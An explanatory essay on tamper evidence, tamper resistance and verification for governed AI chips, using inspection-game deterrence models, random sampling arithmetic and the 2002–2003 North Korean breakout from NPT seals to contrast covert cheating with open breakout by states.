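# Open Breakout and Covert Cheating: What Tamper Evidence Can and Cannot Deter

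## What does tamper evidence do, and whom can it deter?

A seal, enclosure or device is tamper-evident if interfering with it leaves a mark that an inspector can find afterwards. One of the simplest examples is a paper seal across the door of a filing cabinet. Anyone can open the door, but doing so tears the paper, which shows the next inspector that someone has opened it. Nuclear inspectors rely on sturdier seals of the same kind, along with cameras that run day and night, and several groups of researchers have proposed similar protection for the chips that companies and governments use to train and run AI models.

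A tamper-evident seal doesn't prevent anyone from opening a file. It protects the file only if the person who wants to read it is afraid of being discovered. A clerk who wants to read a colleague's file and keep his job has good reason to leave the seal intact, but the seal won't deter a clerk who resigned that morning and plans to carry the files out through the front door. Similarly, a state that promises to limit its use of AI chips could later want to cheat in secret or be willing to break its promise openly, and the chips need very different protection in each case.

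### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper resistance makes interference slow, expensive or difficult, whether or not anyone notices it. A safe is tamper-resistant because opening it takes the right drill and plenty of time, which most burglars don't have. A chip manufacturer can get a similar effect by embedding components in a material that is hard to work with. This may be only a nuisance to an attacker who wants to alter one device, but it is a serious obstacle to one who needs an industrial process for altering ten thousand.

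Tamper response is a device's reaction to interference it detects. The ink tag on a coat in a department store bursts when a thief forces it off, staining the coat. On a chip, sensors can measure the electrical properties of the casing, and an abnormal reading triggers circuits that erase the cryptographic keys the chip needs to start up. Some commercial security modules already work like this. Tamper evidence on a chip is more limited, for instance a way of mounting the parts so that nobody can take them apart and reassemble them without leaving visible traces.

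Whether a measure counts as tamper-resistant or tamper-proof depends on the attacker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a measure tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all of them, and tamper-proof if no relevant attacker could defeat it. The same enclosure might therefore be tamper-proof when the only relevant attackers are smugglers, but merely tamper-resistant when they include an intelligence service. The paper's definition of tamper evidence also requires that an inspector be able to notice the attack quickly and cheaply. A trace that takes a week under an electron microscope to find hardly counts when a data centre holds a hundred thousand chips.

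### What a governed AI chip contains

A governed AI chip is a data-centre AI chip that is used under a licence or agreement and has hardware to check or enforce those terms. Chips are a practical thing to govern because they can't be copied at will, as data and algorithms can, and because few companies make them. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule could cover them and leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. Suitable hardware could report how much computation a training run used, how many chips worked on it together, or roughly where a chip is. It could also refuse to run without permission. Much of this was still only proposed in July 2026, when *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) surveyed ideas ranging from a full-chip "kill switch" to verifiable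 reporting and firmware-based licensing.

The verifier is the party that checks compliance, which could be an inspector, an international body or a rival state. In an agreement between two great powers, each would presumably verify the other. A verifier can send people to inspect the hardware, or check it remotely through attestation. An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or work. The chip signs with a secret key, and the verifier uses the matching public key to confirm that the statement came from that chip and was not altered on the way. If the chip's owner extracts the secret key, they can sign false statements that the verifier cannot distinguish from true ones, so remote attestation still depends on physically protecting the chip.

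An operating licence is a permission that a chip needs at intervals to keep working, signed by the manufacturer, a regulator or some other authority. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip checks the issuer's signature, checks that the licence names that device, and rejects any licence with a lower serial number than the last one it used. An owner therefore cannot forge a licence, share one among many chips or reuse an old one without tampering with the chip.

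The most developed design that combines these parts is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a three-part series for the British research agency ARIA. Its two main components are a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small separate processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in and out. From these it can produce a signed claim, such as "the training of this model took fewer than X operations", without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor, and keeps probes and tools away from them.

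If someone breaches the enclosure, a self-contained detection system wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs the claims. It can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The designers keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. The guarantee processor can require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if none arrives.

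*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the series, describes an enclosure that provides both tamper evidence and tamper response. Its wall contains a conductive mesh, and the chip derives its secret key from tiny electrical irregularities unique to that mesh. Cutting the wall changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer derive the correct key or sign anything. A remote verifier would notice that the chip had stopped attesting, much as an on-site inspector would notice a torn seal.

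Secure enclosures are hard to build around an AI chip. Existing ones protect small devices, whereas a current-generation AI chip in 2025 gave off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of it has to escape through the enclosure wall. Petrie and Aarne also concede that nation-state attackers can probably break the best enclosures now available, though nobody outside those states knows what it would cost them per device.

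### What evidence needs before it can deter

A seal can deter tampering only if inspectors know the chip exists and have the right to inspect it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG series, therefore call for a registry of chips and their owners, so that inspectors could check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. They would also have chips log every period without power and require owners to explain each one, because an owner must switch a chip off before opening it unobserved. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, likewise treats access controls, guards and inspection as a prerequisite, although its inspectors would not have to examine the silicon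 itself.

Inspectors also have to recognise the signs of tampering. Skilled people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. Petrie and Aarne still think it would be difficult to do this to a large fraction of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing, and that seems right, because the cheater would have to escape notice every time.

For tamper evidence to deter an owner, the owner must also care about being discovered. Companies under domestic law generally do, because regulators and courts can act against them and any employee who takes part in a fraud may later report it. Deterrence depends too on how likely discovery seems. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, Petrie and Aarne's example, dozens of employees took part in modifications that let cars pass tests they should have failed. Volkswagen wanted secrecy but cheated anyway, presumably because it expected the secret to hold.

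Finally, discovery must have a consequence, and someone has to know whom to punish. A registry helps here too, since it ties a broken seal to an owner. Consequences are harder to arrange between states than in domestic law. Aarne and Petrie mostly assume that other states can deter any detectable violation by some form of retaliation. In what they call a verification-based agreement, where chips report compliance but do not prevent a breach, the other states would most likely retaliate by no longer complying themselves. That would leave everybody worse off, including the retaliating states, so it is a more awkward threat than a fine.

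If any of these conditions fails, the paper still tears when the door opens, but the tear doesn't change what the owner does.

### Three settings for an attack on a chip

For AI chips, the idea of matching protection to how much the attacker fears discovery goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its most immediate concern was the smuggling of advanced chips to China despite US export restrictions. The report uses "adversary" in the computer-security sense, to mean anyone who tries to get around a mechanism on a chip, whether a company evading a regulation or a hostile government.

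The report distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are "very averse to being discovered". In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but "still want to avoid being caught doing so". In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very significant resources and are "indifferent to this being discovered".

This scale ties an attacker's budget to their fear of discovery, but the two can vary independently. A smuggler who has already sold the chips and left the country may be poor and indifferent to discovery, while a rich state may spend billions on staying hidden. A bigger budget calls for stronger walls and better seals, but a better seal does not deter an attacker who is indifferent to discovery, because seals deter only through the fear of being discovered.

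CNAS called for protection in stages. Firmware updates could soon add an early form of operating licence to exported chips, as an extra precaution for sales to places with a high risk of diversion. The next step was to make the devices tamper-evident, which CNAS thought could be enough "in cases where occasional physical inspections of the hardware are possible". Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, reducing the need for inspections. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to reach adequate hardware security. The report's executive summary does not pair each stage with a setting, but the order makes sense because inspections are useful against an owner who fears being caught, while hardware must resist tampering without inspectors if the owner does not care.

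Later authors have kept the distinction in different ways. O'Gara and colleagues repeat all three settings word for word. Petrie and Aarne work mainly with covert and overt adversaries, and assign each a form of protection. They use tamper evidence to discourage the covert adversary. For the overt one they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get round its rules. Evidence is sufficient, they argue, if the verifier only wants to know whether the chips have complied with the rules so far, since any large-scale tampering would show. But a guarantee about what the chips will do next year is weak if the owner can break the mechanism off then and accept the visible damage.

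Other work assumes that the adversary will not cheat openly. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* assumes an owner who agrees to monitoring, exploits only the gaps that carry little risk of detection, and loses if the verifier catches him once. This is much more favorable to the defender than ordinary computer security, where the defender loses if a single break-in succeeds. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, borrows the term "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. In their model, cheating is not worthwhile once the probability of detection multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the expected gain. The essay argues that even in the worst case, the members of an agreement will want to hide any evasion. That is plausible as long as a state wants to remain a member, but the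 argument does not cover a state that no longer does.

More recent classifications sort attackers along other lines. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, groups adversaries into twelve types by resources (low, medium, high) and position (developer, deployer, user, fine-tuner). These types do not separate adversaries who mind being discovered from those who don't.

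### The covert cheat and the open break

Covert cheating means breaking a rule while pretending to keep it. Open breakout means breaking or leaving an agreement without hiding it, and using the facilities and stocks that were under inspection. A state could do either with the same data centre, chips and engineers, but it would go about the work differently.

The need for secrecy constrains a state that cheats covertly. Petrie and Aarne suppose that a state could put hundreds of specialists on a secret attempt to defeat its chips' protections, far more than a company would dare. But those specialists would have to evade random inspections, foreign intelligence services and tamper-evident enclosures, and each further chip they altered would raise the chance of an inspector picking one. A state that breaks out openly doesn't face these constraints. It might assign thousands of experts to finding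 a flaw, then set up a routine for disabling the protections on its whole fleet, with each further chip requiring only labour and equipment. The verifier would learn nothing new from the torn seals, because the government would already have announced the breakout.

Some conduct falls between open breakout and covert cheating. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government reports a batch of chips lost and nobody can prove otherwise. This is covert diversion, the secret removal of declared items, although everyone can see that the chips are missing. A state can also start by cheating covertly and switch to open breakout when an inspector finds the first altered chip, or when it decides the agreement no longer serves it. In a verification-based agreement, the switch takes no technical effort, since a participant can stop providing attestations at any time.

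If a state openly quit a treaty on AI chips, other governments wouldn't need a seal to learn that it had left, but they would still want to know how many chips it had, what those chips had been doing until then, and how soon it could benefit from leaving. North Korea put nuclear inspectors in a similar position when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Petrie and Aarne leave the open case out of their account of treaty verification because open non-compliance "would render verification systems unnecessary". If a state with a large stock of governed AI chips quit openly, how much would the evidence on those chips still protect everyone else?

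## How likely must discovery be to deter a secret cheat?

How likely discovery must be to deter a state from cheating depends on what the state stands to gain and lose. A state that expects a heavy penalty may give up on a small cheat that inspectors would probably miss, while a state with a great deal to gain may go ahead even if they would probably find it. Game theorists have studied this trade-off since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on arms inspections. The simplest version uses three quantities, which are what a state gains by cheating (G), what it loses if others discover the cheating (C), and the probability that they do (p). G and C must be in the same units, but nobody has a common scale for a year's lead in AI and a round of sanctions, so any numbers for them are illustrations, not estimates.

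### The deterrence condition

Suppose that discovery wipes out the gain. Inspectors find the altered chips, and the other states make the cheat delete the forbidden model before it is of any use. The cheat gains G with probability 1 − p and loses C with probability p, so cheating is a losing bet when

p × C > (1 − p) × G

which rearranges to p > G ÷ (G + C). If G is 10 and C is 40, any p above 0.2 is enough.

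Sometimes the state keeps the gain. Its engineers may have finished their research, and no penalty can make them forget the results. The state then has G whatever happens and pays C with probability p, so the condition becomes

p × C > G

or p > G ÷ C. With the same numbers p has to exceed 0.25, which is only slightly more demanding. If C is 8 instead of 40, the difference is much larger. A cheat that loses its gain on discovery is deterred by any p above 0.56, but for a cheat that keeps its gain the formula gives 1.25, and no probability is that high. Even if discovery is certain, the state comes out 2 ahead.

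In most real cases, a cheat who is discovered probably keeps part of the gain. If k is the share kept, deterrence requires p > G ÷ (C + (1 − k) × G), which gives the two formulas above when k is 0 or 1.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives a condition of each kind. The first is for ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger caught without a ticket pays the fine but not the fare, so he keeps what he saved, and checks deter him once their frequency multiplied by the fine exceeds the fare. In the second, a state under an arms control treaty gains if its cheating goes unnoticed and suffers a net loss if inspectors detect it, which leads to the same threshold as when discovery wipes out the gain. Avenhaus assumes that detection always leaves the state worse off than compliance would have. A state that keeps a gain of 10 and suffers a penalty of 8 violates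 that assumption.

A chance of discovery that is just high enough to deter offers little protection if the state cheats anyway, perhaps because it underestimates p or C. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI development. With its illustrative numbers, a roughly 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time to respond is enough to deter it. A country that tried anyway would succeed about 68% of the time.

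### An open violator has already set p to 1

If the state announces that it is leaving the agreement and sends the inspectors home, discovery is certain, so p is 1 and the condition reduces to C > k × G. The penalty must exceed the part of the gain the state keeps.

Seals affect this calculation only through p. Better seals might raise the probability of discovering a secret cheat from 0.3 to 0.9, which would change the state's decision for many values of G and C. But an open violation is discovered with or without seals, so p is already 1 and better seals cannot raise it. If a state that violates openly gains 10, keeps all of it and loses 8 from being discovered, it comes out 2 ahead even with the best seals available.

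Other states can then change the result only by raising C above 10, for example through sanctions or by racing ahead themselves, or by preventing the state from keeping more than four fifths of its gain. Hardware that stops working when someone breaks into it helps with the second, because it reduces what the state can do with the chips after leaving.

Penalties can sometimes deter even an open break. If C is 40 and G is 10, leaving openly makes the state 30 worse off, so it should stay in. States that do leave openly presumably expect the penalty to be smaller than what they keep, and some may be wrong.

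Research on verification naturally concentrates on p, the probability of discovery. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify what response would deter a violation. That omission matters less for secret cheats, since a high p can make even a modest penalty sufficient as long as discovery wipes out the gain. But deterring an open break depends entirely on the response.

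### The covert adversary in cryptography

Cryptographers have precisely defined the cheat who fears discovery. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied secure computation, which lets parties that distrust one another compute a result from their private data without revealing the data. Two hospitals might use it to count the patients they share without exchanging lists.

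Designers of such protocols had usually assumed one of two opponents. A semi-honest opponent follows the protocol but tries to learn extra information from the messages it receives. A malicious opponent may do anything. Protocols for semi-honest opponents were efficient but gave weak guarantees, while protocols for malicious ones were mostly too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell defined an opponent between the two, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat "but only if they are not caught". They thought this described many commercial, political and diplomatic settings, where people could not risk the embarrassment of being caught.

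The deterrence factor, written ε, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the protection. If a party's strategy would cheat successfully with probability q, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × q. The definition has to include q because a party that plays honestly 99% of the time can be caught at most 1% of the time.

A simple protocol in the conference version of *Security Against Covert Adversaries* achieves this with a random check. One party prepares a scrambled program for the other to run, and could cheat by preparing one that computes something else. It therefore has to send two copies, and the other party opens and inspects one at random before running the remaining copy. If one copy is rigged, the inspection exposes it half the time, so ε is 1/2. If the other party opens nine of ten copies, ε rises to 9/10.

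Aumann and Lindell give three versions of their definition. The two strongest differ in whether a cheat that is caught keeps its gain. In the weaker of the two, it may still learn the other side's secrets, which Aumann and Lindell compare to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. In the strongest, it learns nothing. The choice matters most when ε is 1 and every attempt is detected, because only the strongest version is then as good as full protection against a malicious opponent.

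None of these definitions assumes that the opponent fears exposure. They guarantee that honest parties will detect successful cheating with a given probability, whoever the cheat is. Users must weigh that probability against the benefits of cheating.

### Do members of an agreement wish to stay covert?

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies this model to rival states. It uses the condition above for deterring a cheat that keeps its gain. The working paper adds the loss from being caught and the gain from cheating, since Aumann and Lindell's definitions specify only the probability of being caught. Its argument that random sampling can defend against cheating with few resources assumes that members of an agreement "wish to stay covert".

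A state can prefer to cheat in secret without being deterred from cheating. Suppose it gains 10, keeps the gain even if discovered, and loses 8 on discovery. If the probability of discovery, p, is 0.5, cheating in secret is worth 6 on average and cheating openly is worth 2, so the state prefers secrecy. But it will cheat at any value of p, because it still comes out 2 ahead when discovery is certain. Almost any penalty makes a state prefer secrecy if hiding has no downside, but deterrence requires a penalty larger than the gain the state expects to keep. The working paper's argument depends on deterrence, but the assumption establishes only a preference for secrecy.

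Secrecy is also a burden, and if that burden is large enough, a state may prefer to cheat openly. The working paper presents its threat model as a draft open to correction, so it would be unfair to treat the assumption as a finding.

### How much can inspectors learn from 100 chips?

If a state does want to hide, random sampling can make that difficult at low cost. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put realistic full-scale deployments at around 100,000 accelerators and beyond. Suppose a state has secretly altered 5,000 chips out of 100,000, and inspectors choose 100 at random. Each chip they pick has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. The inspectors therefore find at least one altered chip 99.4% of the time. The same method gives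 the other results here:

| State of the 100,000 chips | How well the inspection works | Chance of at least one alarm among 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 altered | Inspectors spot every altered chip they examine | 99.4% |
| 500 altered | Inspectors spot every altered chip they examine | 39% |
| 5,000 altered | Inspectors spot half the altered chips they examine | 92% |
| None altered | Inspectors wrongly flag 1% of sound chips | 63% |

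The chance of detection depends on the share of chips altered and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. A sample of 100 from a million chips would work just as well if 5% of those chips were altered. The smaller cheat is much harder to find because it involves a smaller share of the fleet. Inspectors would need to examine about 600 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 500.

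Whether 39% is enough depends on the stakes. It is well above the 20% needed when G is 10, C is 40 and discovery wipes out the gain, but below the 56% needed when C is 8. However, 500 altered chips should be worth less to a state than 5,000, which would lower the chance of discovery needed to deter it. *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty* models the same trade-off at a single production site, where more cheating brings a larger gain if undetected but is also more likely to be detected.

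Suppose the gain is proportional to the number of chips, so that 5,000 chips are worth 10 and 500 are worth 1. With a penalty of 8, a p of 0.11 is then enough to deter a 500-chip cheat, and the 39% chance of discovery is well above that. If discovery wipes out the gain, the 100-chip sample gives cheating on any scale an expected loss as long as the penalty exceeds the value of 1,000 chips, which here is 2.

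That changes if the state keeps its gain. At the same value per chip, 20,000 altered chips are worth 40, as much as the heavier penalty. Beyond that number, the state comes out ahead even though inspectors would almost certainly discover the cheating. It would do best to alter the entire fleet, which would amount to cheating almost openly.

A cheat's real gains need not be proportional to the number of chips used. A few hundred chips might be useless for training a large model but enough to run a prohibited one. The MIRI working paper says that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, but it doesn't specify what scale would matter. Without that threshold, nobody can say how many chips inspectors should examine.

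The 92% in the table also rests on the generous assumption that inspectors' mistakes are independent of one another. Suppose there is an even chance that the state has found a way to alter chips that the inspectors' test cannot detect, so that the test fails on every altered chip. The inspectors still miss half the altered chips on average, but their chance of finding at least one falls from 92% to about 50%, below the threshold of 0.56. Mistakes of this kind seem quite likely because, as the working paper points out, an attacker can practise in secret on replicas of the verification system and use only the methods that work.

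Sampling also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), separates checking declared computing from ruling out undeclared computing, such as a hidden data centre. A rational cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect, so the p that matters is roughly the lowest one. If inspectors would catch altered chips 99% of the time but find a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, p is about 0.3.

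### False alarms

The last row of the table describes a state that has done nothing wrong. If inspectors wrongly flag one untampered chip in a hundred, a sample of 100 gives them a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Many innocent faults could cause one, such as a casing cracked in transit or a bad sensor reading.

Both obvious responses to false alarms weaken deterrence. If the verifier dismisses alarms as malfunctions, a real cheat can use the same excuse, and C will rarely apply. If it punishes every alarm, an honest state has less reason to stay honest. Avenhaus adds false alarms to his condition by comparing the expected payoff from cheating with the expected payoff from complying when a state is sometimes wrongly accused. Suppose G is 10 and C is 40, discovery cancels the gain, and the verifier punishes a false alarm as severely as a real violation. At a false-alarm rate of 63%,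 the p needed for deterrence rises from 0.2 to about 0.71, and a state that complies perfectly can expect to lose about 25, so no sensible government would join.

If each examination wrongly flags 1% of sound chips, a second, independent examination of every flagged chip cuts the chance of a false accusation from 63% to about 1%. But inspectors also miss more real tampering. If each examination spots an altered chip only half the time, their chance of confirming at least one of the 5,000 altered chips falls from 92% to 72%. The second examination is usually still worthwhile, because 72% is above most of the thresholds and honest states face little risk of false accusation.

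Aumann and Lindell's definition avoids the problem by requiring a protocol to be "detection accurate", meaning that it almost never accuses an honest party. Otherwise, a real cheat could blame a fault in the protocol. They also give little weight to the excuse that a computer crashed halfway through. An honest party can save its messages to disk and resume, so a crash that destroys everything at the critical moment is highly suspicious. This works for software, which can follow the rules exactly, but it is harder to demand that of 100,000 physical devices.

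A treaty can get closer to it by making access for inspectors a separate obligation. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation. Inspectors who see an odd reading could then ask to examine the chip more closely. An honest state can agree, and a state that refuses has broken the access rule, whatever the reading meant. The MIRI working paper similarly asks both sides to agree in advance on escalating disclosures that end by establishing whether the cause was technical error or malice.

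The verifier may also have to convince others, because part of C usually comes from states that took no part in the inspection. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), one drawback of Aumann and Lindell's original model was that a party that detected cheating could not prove it to anyone else. In 2012 Asharov and Orlandi extended the model so that the honest party obtains a proof any third party can check. A broken seal is poor evidence for outsiders, who have to take the inspectors' word for where it came from and who broke it.

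A verification system that gives more ambiguous evidence may be better both at deterring violations and at avoiding false alarms, as O'Neill (1991) showed with a simple model in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*. American officials in the Cold War wanted systems that gave unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance.

### Inspectors have choices too

So far p has been a fixed number, but inspectors choose how often to inspect, and their choice depends on what they expect to find. Inspection games model both sides' choices together. In this field, including in Avenhaus and Canty's *Inspection Games* (2020), deterrence means an equilibrium, or stable pair of strategies, in which the inspected party complies.

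Ticket inspection in Munich shows why that is hard to achieve. If every passenger paid, checking tickets would waste money, but if nobody checked, passengers would stop paying. In Avenhaus's model, inspectors end up checking just often enough to make a passenger indifferent between buying a ticket and risking the fine, and some passengers still travel without a ticket.

Arms inspections can run into the same problem. If a state complies, inspections produce only occasional false alarms, which harm both sides. The inspector would then rather not inspect, which gives the state a reason to cheat. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to first choose its procedure, including how many false alarms it will tolerate, and announce it credibly. Compliance then becomes an equilibrium. This is an argument for fixing the number of inspections in an AI chip treaty instead of letting the verifier decide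 each year whether they seem worth the trouble.

Arms control officials have often complained that such models assume a state might break an agreement it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that the assumption is unavoidable, because showing that compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would get by cheating.

He also considers gains that grow with time. Suppose that cheating brings in 10 over a full year, and that a state caught cheating keeps what it has gained so far but incurs a fixed penalty. A thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to reveal any cheating. That inspection is enough to deter cheating if the penalty is more than 10. If the penalty is 8, a state that cheats from the first day of the year has a net gain of 2, even though detection is certain. One additional, fully reliable inspection between 20% and 80% of the way through the year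 would deter it, because the state could then never cheat for long enough to gain 8. With one such inspection, the penalty has to be at least 5 if the state can see when the inspection takes place, but only about 3.7 if it cannot.

In this model, a secret cheat's gain stops growing on the day of detection, but a state that breaks out openly can keep adding to its gain after everyone knows about the breakout.

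## What did the seals achieve when North Korea left the nuclear treaty?

North Korea broke out in this way with plutonium. In December 2002 its officials cut the seals at a nuclear site that international inspectors had monitored for eight years. By its own account, North Korea had extracted the plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods by the end of June 2003. Other governments knew about the cut seals within days and spent the months that followed discussing what to do.

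It was also the first state to announce that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under this 1968 treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an inspectorate based in Vienna, check their nuclear material. The case is the closest thing there is to a test of tamper evidence against a state that doesn't hide what it is doing. The test is untidy because North Korea also seems to have cheated in secret, both before the seals went on and at other sites while they were on.

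### The plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement, which lets IAEA inspectors in, took effect only in April 1992. The most important site was Yongbyon, where a small reactor with an electrical output of 5 megawatts produced plutonium inside its uranium fuel. A reprocessing plant there could dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium, which could then be used in a bomb.

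North Korea declared that it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, and obtained a small amount of plutonium. Reprocessing leaves liquid waste, and the plutonium and waste from one batch of fuel should match. The samples that inspectors took on six visits between May 1992 and February 1993 did not match, according to a history of the inspections in the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011). The plutonium and the waste came from different fuel or from different operations, so North Korea had recovered more plutonium than it had admitted. No seal could have revealed this, because a seal only preserves what inspectors know from the day they attach it, and North Korea had separated this plutonium before they arrived.

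In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea stored nuclear waste. It invoked a right to "special inspections" that it had never used before (International Peace Institute 2010). North Korea refused, calling the sites military, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and in 1993 other governments used that time to respond. On 1 April the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it in a joint statement with the United States.

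In May 1994, North Korea began unloading the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors make the measurements that could have clarified the history of the core. This made the open question of the missing plutonium much harder to answer. The unloading was finished by 21 June. A visit by the former US president Jimmy Carter that month defused the crisis, and on 21 October North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze the Yongbyon reactor and related plants and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would supply heavy fuel oil and arrange for two light-water reactors, a type that is less convenient for making weapons material.

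### Eight years under seal

From November 1994 the IAEA monitored the freeze at five facilities: the reactor, the reprocessing plant, a fuel factory and two larger, unfinished reactors. Inspectors were always present at Yongbyon. They sealed equipment and nuclear material, including the pond that held the rods from the reactor, and the IAEA ran 15 cameras around the clock. North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples or make certain measurements, and it provided no accounts of the material in the frozen plants.

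Within those limits, the monitoring worked. The IAEA concluded that no reprocessing took place at the plant between 1994 and 2002. The agency may have been generous in assessing its own monitoring, but North Korea's later conduct supports its conclusion. When North Korea announced in 2003 that it had reprocessed the 8,000 rods, it in effect confirmed that it had left them alone until then.

The seals made secret removal risky, because discovery would have endangered the oil and the new reactors. But they weren't the only reason North Korea refrained. The payments gave it a reason to keep the freeze, and the seals let the United States check that it was getting what it paid for. The record also doesn't separate the effect of the seals from that of the cameras and the inspectors who lived on the site.

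The freeze also did some lasting damage to the plutonium programme. As of 2011, North Korea had not resumed work on the two larger reactors, which would have had a combined output of 250 megawatts, fifty times that of the small one. Plutonium production rises roughly with a reactor's power. Equipment at the fuel factory, already in poor condition, deteriorated further.

However, the rods stayed at Yongbyon, within reach of the reprocessing plant. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), seventeen rounds of technical talks also made no progress on the key issues in the 1992 dispute, and the agency estimated in September 2000 that it would need three to four years to check North Korea's original declaration. The Agreed Framework required full compliance before the main nuclear components of the first new reactor could be delivered, and delivery was scheduled for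 mid-2005. By the end of 2002, it was too late to finish the checks in time, even if North Korea had agreed to them immediately.

### Four days in December

On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make bomb material. North Korea later disputed this. It did not answer the IAEA's requests for an explanation, and in November the international consortium building the new reactors decided to stop the oil shipments, starting in December.

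On 12 December Ri Je Son, the head of North Korea's atomic energy department, wrote to the IAEA that his government was lifting the freeze. He asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras and said that otherwise North Korea might act "unilaterally". Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, offered talks on moving from the freeze to ordinary inspections. His position allowed North Korea to restart the reactor under safeguards, provided that the seals and cameras inspectors needed stayed in place. North Korea replied that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States.

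The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) gives a day-by-day account of what followed. On 21 December North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor and interfered with the cameras. The next day it cut every seal at the pond, which held more than 8,000 rods containing "a significant amount of plutonium". It moved on to the fuel factory on 23 December and the reprocessing plant on 23 and 24 December. On 27 December it told the inspectors to leave, and the last two left on 31 December, taking the cut seals and the camera tapes with them.

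The seals worked about as well as a warning system could. Inspectors told ElBaradei about the first cuts the same day, and nobody disputed that North Korea had made them. But Ri's letter had arrived nine days earlier, so the cut seals added little new information.

The seals were more useful for what they showed about the preceding eight years. Because they had been intact, other governments knew roughly what North Korea was starting with: a pond full of unreprocessed rods and an idle reactor. They didn't know how much plutonium it had kept from before 1992. The evidence from the seals stopped just as reprocessing was about to begin. After 31 December the IAEA also lost sight of the rods, and it reported that it could no longer verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material. By late February 2003 it could see signs of activity at the reactor in satellite images but, according to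 its chronology, could not verify that the reactor was running.

The timing of the oil cut-off also matters because losing the oil was part of C, the penalty in the deterrence condition that made it worthwhile to leave the seals alone. Once the shipments had stopped because of the suspected enrichment programme, North Korea could no longer lose them by cutting the seals. It still stood to lose the new reactors, but those were years away and depended on inspections it had refused for a decade. Punishing North Korea for suspected cheating at a secret site was reasonable, but it removed much of the deterrent against cutting the seals at the known site.

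### One day's notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. The announcement started a legal dispute that the treaty's parties had still not settled years later.

Article X of the treaty gives each party the right to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must notify all other parties and the Security Council three months in advance and explain what the events are. The state itself judges whether its supreme interests are at stake, so Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, treats withdrawal as a unilateral right of every party. The notice period is meant to give the Security Council an opportunity to deal with a withdrawal that might threaten international peace, as Bunn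 and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal*, which calls on the Council to do so.

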